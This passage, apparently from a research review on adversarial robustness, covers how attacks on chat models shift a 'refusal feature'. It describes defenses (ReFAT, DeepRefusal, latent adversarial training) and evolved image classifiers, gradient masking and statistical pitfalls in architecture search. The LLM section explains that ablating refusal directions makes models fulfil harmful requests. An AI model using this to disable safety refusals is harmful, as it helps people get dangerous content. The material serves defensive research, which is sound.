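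Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the activations of an unmodified model and stopped the answer whenever the classifier detected harmful content. Across four attacks and a test with no attack, this cut Llama's harmful answers from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attackers did not know about the classifier, so the comparison favors it. Still, the result shows that when an attack gets past a model's refusals, the model's activations contain information that the answer is harmful, but the model does not use it to refuse.

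### Training without the refusal signal

Chat models decide whether to refuse partly by means of a simple internal signal. Average the activations at the end of many harmful requests, subtract the average for harmless ones, and the result is a direction that researchers call the refusal feature:

r = average h(harmful) − average h(harmless)

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found that four different attacks all shift activations roughly opposite to r, making the activations for a harmful request more like those for a harmless one. To test whether this shift is why the attacks succeed, they reset the refusal feature to its usual value for harmful requests during the attacks. Most of the attacks then failed. In an ordinary model, then, attacks change the refusal feature, and the feature has a large effect on whether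 they succeed.

Their method, ReFAT, makes the model practise without this signal. On a random share p of the harmful training requests, it subtracts r from the activations at every layer, and the model must refuse anyway:

loss = −p · E[log P(refusal | h − r)] − (1 − p) · E[log P(refusal | h)] − E[log P(helpful answer | h)]

The first two terms use harmful requests and the third uses harmless ones. Because the activations change during training, the method recalculates r every four steps from 32 requests of each kind. To lower the first term, the model has to distinguish requests using other cues.

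Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with further refusal training on the same data but with the signal left in place. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled, first with the refusal feature removed and then under a gradient-based attack on the prompt:

| Model and test | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, feature removed | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
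| Llama 3 8B, prompt attack | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B, feature removed | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Mistral 7B, prompt attack | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Gemma 7B, feature removed | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 7B, prompt attack | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% |

The rows for the removed feature show that its effect clearly shrinks. The model still refuses without it, so something else must now drive much of the decision, which makes this a case of rerouting. The evidence for rerouting is stronger here than in the image networks, where few experiments deleted the old features to see whether the decision survived. It is unknown whether an attack still moves the refusal feature as far as before, because Yu and colleagues analysed that response only in the original models.

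Sample answers from Yu and colleagues suggest that, after ReFAT, the old feature may still affect how an answer begins but have much less effect on whether the model complies, which would be a modest case of repurposing. With the feature removed, the original Llama opened in a friendly, compliant tone and then gave a harmful answer. The ReFAT version opened in a similar tone but then refused. The paper shows only a couple of such answers, so this is weak evidence at most.

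Many of the remaining failures that Yu and colleagues describe with the new cues involve languages other than English or very informal speech, which differ from the instructions used to calculate r. Yu and colleagues suggest calculating r from more varied instructions.

### Attempts to build in several signals

The figures for ReFAT need confirmation. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left it out of their comparison because it had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results. They instead used a related method, DeepRefusal, which also trains a model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed. Across five models and six attacks, DeepRefusal allowed 3.3% of harmful requests, so the general approach seems to work.

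Coalson and Hong's own method repeats the removal. In each round, they find the direction that currently matters most for refusal, remove it along with all those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse without them. For comparison, they trained a second version, removing only the newest direction in each round.

In each of the two versions of Llama 3 8B, adding any one of five learned directions to the activations for harmless requests made the model refuse more than a fifth of them. But when Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions, harmful answers rose from 0% to only 1% in the main version and from 0% to 97% in the comparison. Adding directions alone would not have revealed this difference, because several directions can each cause refusal without providing a backup for one another.

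It is less clear what produces refusal in the main version. The first five directions were active on harmful requests, but the last five hardly were. The model still refuses with all ten removed, so it must be using something else, perhaps a nonlinear combination of activations, as Coalson and Hong suggest. This is good evidence of rerouting, though the destination is unknown.

Prompt attacks still weakened the first five directions by 10–58%, but no attack suppressed all five at once. The network therefore still responds to attacks, and its individual signals remain vulnerable, but its decision survives.

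### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses the same min-max objective as ordinary adversarial training but perturbs the activations of a hidden layer, within an L2 norm bound, instead of the input. This might lead the model to spread refusal over many directions, so that no single perturbation could switch it off.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found the opposite in Llama 2 7B. They compared the standard chat model with two further versions, one trained against perturbations of the word embeddings and the other with LAT at the fourth layer. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they took the difference between the two activations and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation:

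| Model | First direction | Second direction | Refusals after removing the model's own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbations | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

In the LAT model, two directions hold about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the standard model. Removing a single direction disabled refusal at least as thoroughly as in the standard model. The small difference between these two models' refusal rates could easily be chance, since their confidence intervals overlap. The model trained on embedding perturbations had a clear advantage. Removing LAT's refusal direction also did the most damage in all three models. Removal worked best at layer 14 in every version, so LAT does not seem to have moved refusal to other layers.

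The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so they must differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness. The second direction may therefore have little to do with refusal, and Abbas and colleagues did not test its effect separately. They also studied only one base model.

Yu and colleagues got results consistent with this when they tested a Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained with a later form of LAT. Under the gradient-based prompt attack, it fulfilled 9.1% of harmful requests, fewer than the ReFAT version. With the refusal feature removed, it fulfilled 45.0%, not far below the original model's 53.3%. So LAT protected the model against changes to the prompt but left it dependent on the same kind of signal. The simplest explanation is that attacks no longer move the refusal feature as far, although its effect is nearly as large as before. LAT would then be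 suppressing the model's response to the attack, whereas ReFAT mainly reduces the feature's effect. To confirm this, researchers would need to measure how far the same attacks shift the refusal feature before and after LAT.

An overall robustness score may not show this difference. In Coalson and Hong's comparison, LAT models allowed 2.1% of harmful requests on average and their own models allowed 1.6%, but the gap narrowly missed statistical significance.

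The training data may matter as much as the method. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and linked its fragile, low-dimensional refusal signal to training examples whose refusals repeatedly start with the same words. More varied openings could spread the signal over more directions and make it harder to remove. Labunets measures this spread by the stable rank, which is the sum of all squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For the differences that Abbas and colleagues analysed, the stable rank is one divided by the first direction's share, or about 1.9 for LAT, 2.0 for the standard model and 2.3 for the version trained on embedding perturbations. The order matches how well the three models kept refusing, though three models are too few to establish a rule. Because the wording of refusals may affect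 these results, a fair comparison of training methods has to use the same refusal texts for all of them. Otherwise, a change in wording could be mistaken for a change in mechanism.

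## Networks evolved to be robust

Most of the robust networks described so far were trained to resist attacks. Evolutionary search can instead train every candidate on clean images alone, attack the trained networks and keep the most robust. Adversarial examples then never update the weights, so any robustness must come from the architecture or from the choice among trained networks.

The internal change could therefore differ. Adversarial training adjusts each weight to lower the loss under attack, so it can weaken one fragile feature without changing others. Ordinary training of an evolved architecture still rewards any feature that predicts the label, however fragile. For such a network to be robust, its architecture has to make fragile features harder to learn, damp their responses or limit their effect on the output.

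### One generation of NERO-Net

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, evolved convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 in this way. NERO-Net encodes a network as a list of units, such as convolutional blocks, pooling blocks and the final classifier. Grammar rules set the values that each unit can take, for example 16 to 256 filters and either of two activation functions. The encoding also records which earlier units feed each unit. In the main part of the network, a unit can take its input from up to five units back and can bypass the one directly before it. One generation then has five steps:

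1. Copy the best network found so far four times.
2. Mutate each copy at random. The mutation rate is 35% for duplicating a layer, 25% each for adding and removing one, and 15% each for adding and removing a connection.
3. Train each copy on 43,000 clean images, for 10 minutes by default and 30 at most.
4. Test it on 3,500 other images, and attack the ones it classifies correctly, using FGSM with a budget of 8/255.
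5. Combine the two results into a score, and keep the best of the parent and its four offspring as the next parent.

Mutations can also change the optimiser and the learning rate, so offspring may inherit better training settings as well as a better architecture. Valentim and colleagues ran the search five times, for 100 generations each. Every run started from NSGA-Net, an architecture that an earlier evolutionary search had found.

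The score is

F = 17CA / (C + 16A)

where C is the clean accuracy and A is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM. A network with C = 0.80 and A = 0.10 scores 0.57, and raising A to 0.30 lifts the score to 0.73. If A is zero, so is the score, however accurate the network is on clean images. To avoid rejecting every early candidate, the search uses clean accuracy alone until the population's average reaches 80%.

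Because A covers only correctly classified images, the score can favour a network that gives every image the same label. A network that labels every image "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10, and no attack can change its output, so A is 1 and the score is 0.11. A far more useful network with C = 0.80 and A = 0.005 scores only 0.08. Valentim and colleagues saw preliminary searches drift towards such single-label networks, so they now penalise any network that gives the same label more than 90% of the time. These networks are an extreme case of suppression, since attacks fail only because the output doesn't depend on the image.

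The choice of attack matters more. Valentim and colleagues used FGSM because it is fast and because they expected stronger attacks to reduce almost every candidate's score to zero, leaving no differences to select on. But FGSM takes only a single gradient step, so the search rewards anything that defeats that step, whether through gradient masking or real changes to the features.

### Early claims of built-in robustness

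In *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, Kotyan and Vargas (2019) reported an evolved architecture that was "inherently robust" after training on clean images alone. Their search kept separate populations of layers, blocks and whole networks, so networks could share parts. It made each new network by applying five random mutations to an existing one. The new network competed only with the one most similar in structure, which kept the population varied.

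They scored each network by adding its clean accuracy to its accuracy on 2,812 stored adversarial images. They also gave this score to two existing search methods, DeepArchitect and SMASH, and compared the results with searches for accuracy alone:

| Search method | What the search rewarded | Error on clean images | Error on stored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepArchitect | Accuracy | 11% | 79% |
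| DeepArchitect | Accuracy and robustness | 25% | 75% |
| SMASH | Accuracy | 4% | 89% |
| SMASH | Accuracy and robustness | 23% | 82% |
| Kotyan and Vargas | Accuracy | 17% | 47% |
| Kotyan and Vargas | Accuracy and robustness | 18% | 42% |
| Kotyan and Vargas, convolutions only | Accuracy and robustness | 25% | 45% |

Kotyan and Vargas's search had reached 47% error on the stored attacks before its score included robustness, and rewarding robustness lowered the error by only 5 percentage points. Most of the advantage over the other two methods therefore came from the kinds of network the search could build, which is also how they explain it.

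The winning network has an unusual structure, with four fully connected layers between convolutional ones, followed by several parallel paths with different numbers of filters. Each fully connected layer expands its input into more dimensions. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that this expansion makes the classes easier to separate and that the paths learn different features. If superposition makes networks fragile, the extra dimensions could also reduce interference, and the parallel paths could compensate for one another's errors. But Kotyan and Vargas did not measure any activations, and their own control weakens the explanation based on extra dimensions. Without any fully connected layers, the error on the stored attacks was only 3 points higher, although the clean error rose by 7.

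A bigger problem is that Kotyan and Vargas never attacked the evolved network itself. The stored images came from attacks on a ResNet, a capsule network and two defended ResNets. An unusual architecture may resist these images because it differs from the networks they were designed to fool, and it could still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. Their claim that the evolved network rivals adversarial training therefore goes beyond the evidence.

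*Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2019) describes a narrower search that used a standard residual module for every layer and evolved only the connections between modules, aiming for both clean accuracy and robustness. This design can isolate the effect of the connections, unlike a search that also changes the layers.

### Networks evolved for accuracy alone

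Networks evolved only for accuracy should show some robustness if evolution tends to produce robust structures, but five such networks all failed under a strong attack. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, tested them on CIFAR-10, one from a search called DENSER and four from NSGA-Net. Under FGSM at 8/255, their accuracy ranged from 16% to 55%, compared with 29% for a hand-designed network, WRN-28-10. Repeating FGSM from ten random starting points lowered the range to 6–27%. An attack with 50 small steps reduced every network's accuracy to 0%.

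The networks made different errors, even at zero accuracy. The hand-designed network misclassified images of every kind, most often as birds or cats. DENSER mostly mistook animals for other animals and vehicles for other vehicles. Attacks may therefore work through different features in the two networks, but a table of misclassifications isn't enough to identify them.

The 2022 study also shows why a fair comparison of two networks' responses has to fix the size of the attack on the original image. The NSGA-Net models rescale the colour values before the first layer, which makes a perturbation about four times as large. When Valentim and colleagues applied the attack budget after this rescaling instead of before it, one model's accuracy under their strongest L2 attack rose from 0.11% to 40.10%, although the network itself had not changed.

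One evolved network, DENSER, seemed to be an exception because it kept 18.10% accuracy under the same L2 attack at a budget of 0.5. But in Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, three stronger versions of PGD each reduced its accuracy to less than 0.45%. DENSER's last layer converts the class scores into probabilities, and the 2024 study removed this step so the attacks could use the scores directly. The earlier attack had probably stalled because the conversion flattened the gradient.

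### Where clean and attacked images separate

The 2024 study also used t-SNE to examine the internal activations of DENSER and WRN-28-10. This method plots a layer's activations as points on a two-dimensional map, generally placing similar activations close together. A clean image and its attacked version overlap if the attacked version is closer to the clean image on this map than any clean image of another class is.

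In the early layers of both networks, almost all pairs overlapped. Under the L-infinity attack, DENSER's overlap dropped sharply at the fourth of its ten convolutional layers, recovered almost completely a few layers later, and fell to zero at the last. Under the L2 attack, its largest drop came at the last convolutional layer. In WRN-28-10, overlap under the L2 attack fell below 40% at the 23rd of 28 convolutional layers and did not recover.

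The recovery in DENSER might mean that the middle layers suppress part of the response to the attack, though later layers evidently undo the benefit. However, t-SNE draws a new map for each layer and does not preserve the sizes of differences. The next layers may amplify a response that was too small to separate a pair on one map. Valentim and colleagues also used only one trained copy of each network, and the WRN-28-10 results did not recur when they retrained it.

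Neither network resists the attacks, so the study shows where an evolved network fails but not how one could resist them. It also measures only the response, not the effect.

### NERO-Net's results

The best network from the five NERO-Net runs had 87.49% clean accuracy and 33.25% accuracy under FGSM. Most of the leading candidates had used their full 30 minutes of training, so Valentim and colleagues trained the winning architecture again for longer, still on clean images. They did the same with NSGA-Net, the starting architecture, and then trained both adversarially against 7-step PGD. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The figures under attack count only images that the network classifies correctly when they are clean:

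| Training | Attack | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | None | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Clean images | FGSM, 8/255 | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Clean images | PGD, 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Clean images | PGD, L2 budget 0.5 | 0.28% | 8.69% |
| Adversarial | None | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial | Two AutoAttack attacks, L2 budget 0.5 | 60.79% | 70.98% |

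When trained on clean data, the evolved architecture is 8 points more accurate than its ancestor under FGSM, but 20 steps of PGD reduce its accuracy to 0.13%. Its AutoAttack score, which Valentim and colleagues don't report, would almost certainly be close to zero too. They say it would be misleading to call the network robust. At this perturbation budget, it has no robustness that suppressing or repurposing features could explain.

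Even NERO-Net's FGSM accuracy is unexceptional. It scored 44.76% over the whole test set, including images it gets wrong without an attack. One of the NSGA-Net models in the 2022 study scored 55.06% by the same measure, although its search rewarded only accuracy and low computation. That model was also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, but it shows that a network can reach this level of FGSM accuracy without being selected for it.

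After adversarial training, NERO-Net scores 33.96% under AutoAttack on the whole test set, compared with about 40% for its ancestor, NSGA-Net. Valentim and colleagues point out that NERO-Net has 26.72 million parameters to NSGA-Net's 3.37 million, and that the training settings may suit smaller networks better, but they have not tested this. So far, the architecture that helped against a single gradient step seems to give adversarial training no advantage at 8/255.

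The L2 results are more promising. Valentim and colleagues interpret NERO-Net's 10-point lead after adversarial training as resistance to a second kind of attack. But NERO-Net may also do better against small perturbations and worse against large ones, whatever the kind of attack. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an L2 norm of 1.74, about 3.5 times the L2 budget of 0.5. Testing several budgets under each norm would separate these explanations.

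The winning architecture has 13 main convolutional blocks, seven blocks that shrink the image and four fully connected layers before the output. Some connections skip over the shrinking blocks, which is unusual in hand-designed networks. Five of the seven shrinking blocks average neighbouring activations. This cancels changes that alternate between neighbours, as the smooth filters of adversarially trained networks do, so it can suppress a response without adversarial training. But nobody has checked whether this happens in NERO-Net, and Valentim and colleagues leave analysing its structure to future work.

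### What selection adds

*ResNet-GA* (Wang, Liao and Liu, 2026) evolves much less of the network. It keeps the layout of a 32-layer ResNet and evolves only the number of channels at each stage. It also mixes adversarial images, generated in advance, into the candidates' training, so a gain in robustness could come from the weights as well as the architecture.

The gains in accuracy under FGSM were small. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-32 scored 20.9%, compared with 22.5% for a network evolved with only ordinary images and 22.9% for one evolved with FGSM images. On Mini-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the network evolved with only ordinary images did best, at 30.9%, compared with 28.4% for the one evolved with FGSM images and 26.8% for the standard network. Wang and colleagues give one figure per network and no measure of variation, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

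Kotyan and Vargas similarly found that searching for accuracy alone produced most of their networks' resistance to the stored attacks. In both cases, rewarding robustness added little or no consistent benefit. Any internal difference between these networks and standard ones may therefore be a side effect of their architecture and have little to do with selection for robustness.

### When an attack helps the network

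Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*, had a different aim. They wanted networks that resist attacks designed for another network, the reference. Their method combines evolution with an extra term in the training loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · cos(g, g₀)

Here g is the gradient of the new network's loss with respect to the image, g₀ is the same gradient for the reference network, and λ is a constant. The extra term is lowest when the gradients point in opposite directions, so it trains the new network to be vulnerable to different image changes than the reference network.

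In each generation, four or five networks produced two offspring each. A network's score was the lower of its accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on images attacked through the reference. Each offspring replaced the network closest to it in structure if it scored higher. After 50 generations on CIFAR-10, the best network had 54.12% accuracy on attacked images. The reference architecture had 42.90% with the extra loss term and 23.10% without it, so the loss term added about 20 points and the evolved architecture another 11. Clean accuracy was about 80% in all three cases.

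In a smaller experiment, with 10,000 training images and a simpler reference, the evolved network classified 57.80% of clean images correctly but 63.17% of attacked ones. Operiano and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and consider it specific to small datasets. The loss term may explain it. The attack changes each image in the direction that makes the correct class less likely for the reference. If the evolved network's gradient points the opposite way, the same change makes the correct class more likely.

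A network that ignored the perturbation would score about the same on clean and attacked images. This network must respond to the pattern in a way that favors the right answer, which is the clearest sign in these evolutionary studies that a network uses an adversarial pattern. The reference architecture, trained with the same loss term, improved even more, from 53.40% on clean images to 63.06% on attacked ones, so evolution was not responsible.

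The result also doesn't show which quantity changed sign, because the gradient with respect to the image combines each feature's response with its effect on the margin. Suppose the attack raises a texture feature by 3 in the reference network, where each unit lowers the margin by 1. In the new network, the feature might still rise by 3 but with each unit now raising the margin by 1, which would be repurposing. Or it might fall by 3 and keep its old effect. The gradient would be the same in both cases. Because Operiano and colleagues attacked only other networks, their results also don't show how well the evolved network would resist a direct attack.

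### The missing experiment

Dong and colleagues list several more searches for robust architectures, including TAM-NAS, which balances clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and network size. They also describe two methods that evolve a network's weights, SNES and SMC-ES, but these produce control policies and score them on reward and safety constraints. The survey describes all these methods by what they search for and how they score candidates. The studies of evolved image classifiers discussed above report scores and structure, but none measures whether an evolved network that withstands strong attacks ignores the adversarial pattern or uses it.

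Such an experiment requires a network with some robustness to explain. With clean training, NERO-Net has almost none at 8/255, but it may have some at smaller perturbation budgets. The experimenter would run a strong attack on the class scores of NERO-Net and NSGA-Net at increasing budgets and look for a range where NERO-Net does clearly better.

The next step would be to train both architectures on clean images and adversarially, with several seeds each. Comparing the two architectures after clean training isolates what evolution changed, and comparing the two versions of NSGA-Net isolates what adversarial training changed. If the same features respond less in both comparisons, evolution and adversarial training work in similar ways. If the features respond less after adversarial training, but after evolution they still respond as strongly and no longer affect the output, the two work differently.

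The experimenter could match features across the networks with a crosscoder, then measure how each feature responds to an attack designed for the network being tested and to a set of perturbations applied to every network. The shared perturbations help because an attack designed for one network may barely move a feature to which that network is still sensitive, as in the modular addition example, and this could be mistaken for suppression. The usual interventions would then measure the feature's effect and reveal any compensation.

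If averaging blocks suppress adversarial patterns by themselves, they should do so even in an untrained network with random weights, shrinking its response to those patterns more than its response to ordinary changes in the image. If this difference appears only after training, the architecture must work by influencing which features the network learns.

Evolving the weights directly would give the cleanest comparison with adversarial training, because both methods could start from the same ordinary network and keep its wiring, and the experimenter could follow each neuron from one generation to the next. Random mutation might favour repurposing, since a mutation to a single outgoing weight in the last hidden layer can immediately change a channel's effect on a class score. Reducing a channel's response to one pattern may require changing many of its incoming weights together, and a channel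 that reads 64 others through a 3-by-3 filter has 576 of them. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once, so it can suppress the response more easily. This is only a conjecture, but a small network trained on MNIST would be enough for a first test.

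## Does the search result hold up? Seeds, selection and random baselines

An evolutionary search keeps the candidate with the highest robustness score, and that score is partly due to luck. Experimenters therefore have to check that the result holds up before looking for a mechanism behind it.

### The luckiest of 100 networks

Suppose a search produces 100 equally robust networks, each of which would classify 40% of all images correctly under a certain attack. An experimenter tests every network on 1,000 images. Some networks happen to score above 40% and others below it. The typical size of this chance error, the standard error, is

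√(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0155

or 1.55 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the truth. The winner will therefore seem to be about 43.9% robust, which is 3.9 points too high. Testing on 10,000 images cuts the excess to about 1.2 points, while trying 1,000 candidates on 1,000 images each raises it to about 5.

Experimenters usually test all the candidates on the same images, so the errors aren't fully independent. An easy set of images raises every score without helping one network beat another. If the networks share half the variance in this way, the excess shrinks from 3.9 points to about 2.7.

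Statisticians call this selection-induced bias. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, note that it is negligible for a handful of models but tends to grow with the number of candidates and when each choice builds on earlier ones. Both conditions apply to evolutionary search, which tests many candidates and derives each generation from earlier winners. McLatchie and Vehtari estimate the bias from the expected size of the largest of many chance errors, much as in the example above, and correct for it.

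A simpler fix is to retest the winner on images not used in the search, but this removes only the luck that came from the images. Suppose retraining the same architecture also changes its robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of 100 architectures then scores about 5.4 points too high. Testing on new images removes about 2.8 of these points. The other 2.6 are a real advantage of this trained network but not of its architecture, and removing them requires retraining the architecture from new seeds. Valentim and colleagues did this for NERO-Net, averaging over ten training runs.

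### When a network defeats only the attack

Fresh images and new seeds don't help if the attack itself is too weak. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are a poor guide to its weak points, although the weak points are still there. Suppose an attacker can change only the brightness of an image, by up to 8 steps. The network's decision margin varies as follows:

| Change in brightness | −8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +8 |
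|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −1.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |

FGSM uses only the slope at the clean image. A slight brightening lowers the margin, so FGSM brightens the image by the full 8 steps. The margin rises to 3.0 and the attack fails, although darkening the image by 8 steps would have fooled the network. PGD can get stuck in the small dip in the margin near the clean image unless it also starts from other points within the budget.

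A search that selects for accuracy under FGSM favours networks with such a dip, so later generations may get better at defeating FGSM without becoming more robust.

The ranking of networks can reverse when the attack gets stronger. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared five hand-designed networks with five found by automated search. All ten were trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the searches did not aim for robustness. Under FGSM at 8/255, four of the five searched networks beat every hand-designed one, and the best, an NSGA-Net, reached 66% accuracy. Under ten steps of PGD, the searched networks scored 3–11% and the hand-designed ones 20–26%. Even 20–26% is probably an overestimate, because the study's ordinary ResNet-18 scored 24%, while the one Balogh and Jelasity attacked at the same budget scored 0%.

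Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, show that selecting networks on a weak attack can miss much more robust ones. They attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small image classifiers that differ only in the operations inside a repeated block. Searches for high accuracy under FGSM at 1/255 found networks that scored 66–69% under that attack. Under APGD, one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack, the same networks scored only 21–23%, while the best network in the collection scored 54%. They used APGD with the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish, so part of that 54% may itself come from masking.

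Using a stronger attack during the search seems to improve robustness. In *A3D*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) ran one random search that rewarded accuracy under FGSM and another that rewarded accuracy under a strong combination of attacks. The best network from the first search scored 43.6% under PGD, and the best from the second scored 50.6%. The second network had lower clean accuracy, at 83.0% compared with 88.6%. Each figure comes from a single network.

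Gradient masking can look just like suppression inside the network, because a fragile feature may barely respond to an attack that pushes the image in the wrong direction. Perturbations found without gradients can help reveal the masking.

### Would random search have done as well?

The natural control for evolution is random search, which draws architectures independently at random, trains and scores each one, and keeps the best. If random search does as well with the same resources, deriving new candidates from earlier winners gave evolution no advantage over trying many architectures at random.

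*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared random search with published search methods on ordinary accuracy. Earlier studies had given random search as few as 1 or 24 candidates on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 700 by stopping the training of poor candidates early. Their best result had a test error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method.

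Luck affects this comparison too, because the 2.85% came from the best of ten training runs of the winning architecture, which averaged 3.03% with a standard deviation of 0.13. The best of ten such runs should be about 2.83% by chance alone. DARTS, a gradient-based search method, averaged 2.78% when Li and Talwalkar reran it, so a more elaborate search still had a small advantage.

Scoring candidates after brief training adds more noise. In the rerun of DARTS, the architecture that ranked first of four after 100 passes through the training data ranked last after 600. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that introduced search methods at leading conferences since 2018. None was exactly reproducible, and even those with code gave no random seeds.

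Benchmarks now allow a fairer test for robustness. Jung and colleagues stored the scores of all 6,466 networks, so that a search can look up a candidate's score instead of training it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under Adversarial Training*, then trained the same architectures adversarially, with three seeds each, using about 107,000 hours of GPU time over three image datasets. Both groups ran every search method 100 times. Local search, one of these methods, repeatedly makes a small change to an architecture and keeps the improvements. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10:

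| Search method | Jung and colleagues, clean training, FGSM at 1/255 | Wu and colleagues, adversarial training, PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 67.3% | 47.1% |
| Evolution | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| Local search | 69.1% | 48.1% |
| Best network in the collection | 69.2% | 48.2% |

Evolution beat random search by 1.6 points in the first benchmark and 0.7 in the second, but the simpler local search beat both. Jung and colleagues used the same test images for selection and for reporting scores, so their scores include some selection bias.

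Random search does well here partly because the collection is small. Each search in the second benchmark could try 150 of the 6,466 networks. The best of 150 drawn at random ranks about 43rd on average, and the 43rd-best network is evidently almost as robust as the best. Evolutionary search might have a bigger advantage in a much larger space where good architectures are rare.

Rewarding robustness instead of clean accuracy made little difference for adversarially trained networks. The evolutionary search reached 47.8% accuracy under PGD when it rewarded PGD accuracy and 47.6% when it rewarded clean accuracy. The adversarially trained networks ranked almost identically on the two measures, with a correlation of 0.985.

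Wu and colleagues also compared their ranking with the one from clean training. PGD accuracy at 8/255 after clean training had a correlation of only 0.38 with PGD accuracy after adversarial training, compared with 0.97 for clean accuracy after clean training. The first correlation is probably low because PGD at this budget leaves cleanly trained networks with almost no accuracy, so their ranking is mostly noise. This helps explain why NERO-Net beat its ancestor under FGSM after clean training but lost to it at the same budget after adversarial training.

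Sun and colleagues found a larger advantage for evolution. Their evolutionary search found a network that scored 58.4% under FGSM and 45.2% under PGD, compared with 54.2% and 43.6% for random search. But evolution used 12 GPU-days and random search 1.15, so random search could have tried about ten times as many candidates in the same GPU time. The scores also move in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests a test on 500 images. The standard error of each score would then be about 2.2 points, more than the difference under PGD. Evolution also scored higher on images with artificial snow, 79.3% to 72.7%, a gap that image sampling is unlikely to explain. SmoothDARTS, a gradient-based search, beat evolution under both attacks, with 61.0% and 53.0%, and used less than one GPU-day.

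### How many runs are enough?

The effect of the seed on robustness varies by setting. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points in accuracy under PGD over five training runs of a ResNet-18. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeds, for attacks that change only a few pixels.

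Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found a far larger spread in certified robustness, the share of test images for which a program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. At a budget of 0.007 on the 0-to-1 scale, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of almost 29 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

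The choice of budget makes the spread look especially large. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, about 30 points for every 0.001. Networks that start to fail at budgets only about 0.001 apart could therefore score very differently at 0.007. Le and Cao tested only 100 images per network and did not train the networks to be robust. On photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was smaller, at 5 to 12 points. The result shows that stable clean accuracy doesn't guarantee stable robustness, but it doesn't show that robust accuracy under an ordinary attack is equally unstable.

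They also tested whether seeds that score well on some images score well on others. When they split the 100 images in half, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars photographs. Fifty images may be too few to test this for Mars, because a score on 50 images has a standard error of about 7 points, and the seeds differed by only 5.9 points on the full set.

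The spread between runs determines how many runs a comparison needs. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and d the difference that the experimenter wants to detect. With n runs per group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is s√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be about 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for n gives

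n ≈ 16(s/d)²

With s = 0.7 points, detecting a 1-point difference requires about 8 runs per group, and detecting a half-point difference requires about 32. With s = 28.9 points, detecting even a 10-point difference requires about 134 runs per group. When the formula gives only one or two runs, a few more are still needed to estimate s.

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. None reported a confidence interval, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. The spread that Le and Cao measured themselves came from other networks and data, so it can't show that those improvements are false, but without repeated runs, readers can't tell whether they are real.

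Retraining NERO-Net ten times provides evidence about that architecture, but testing a claim about the search method requires repeating the whole search. Li and Talwalkar repeated one random search six times, and the average errors of the winning architectures ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%, with a standard deviation of about 0.065 percentage points. With that spread, detecting a difference of 0.05 points between two search methods would take about 27 complete searches of each.

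### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

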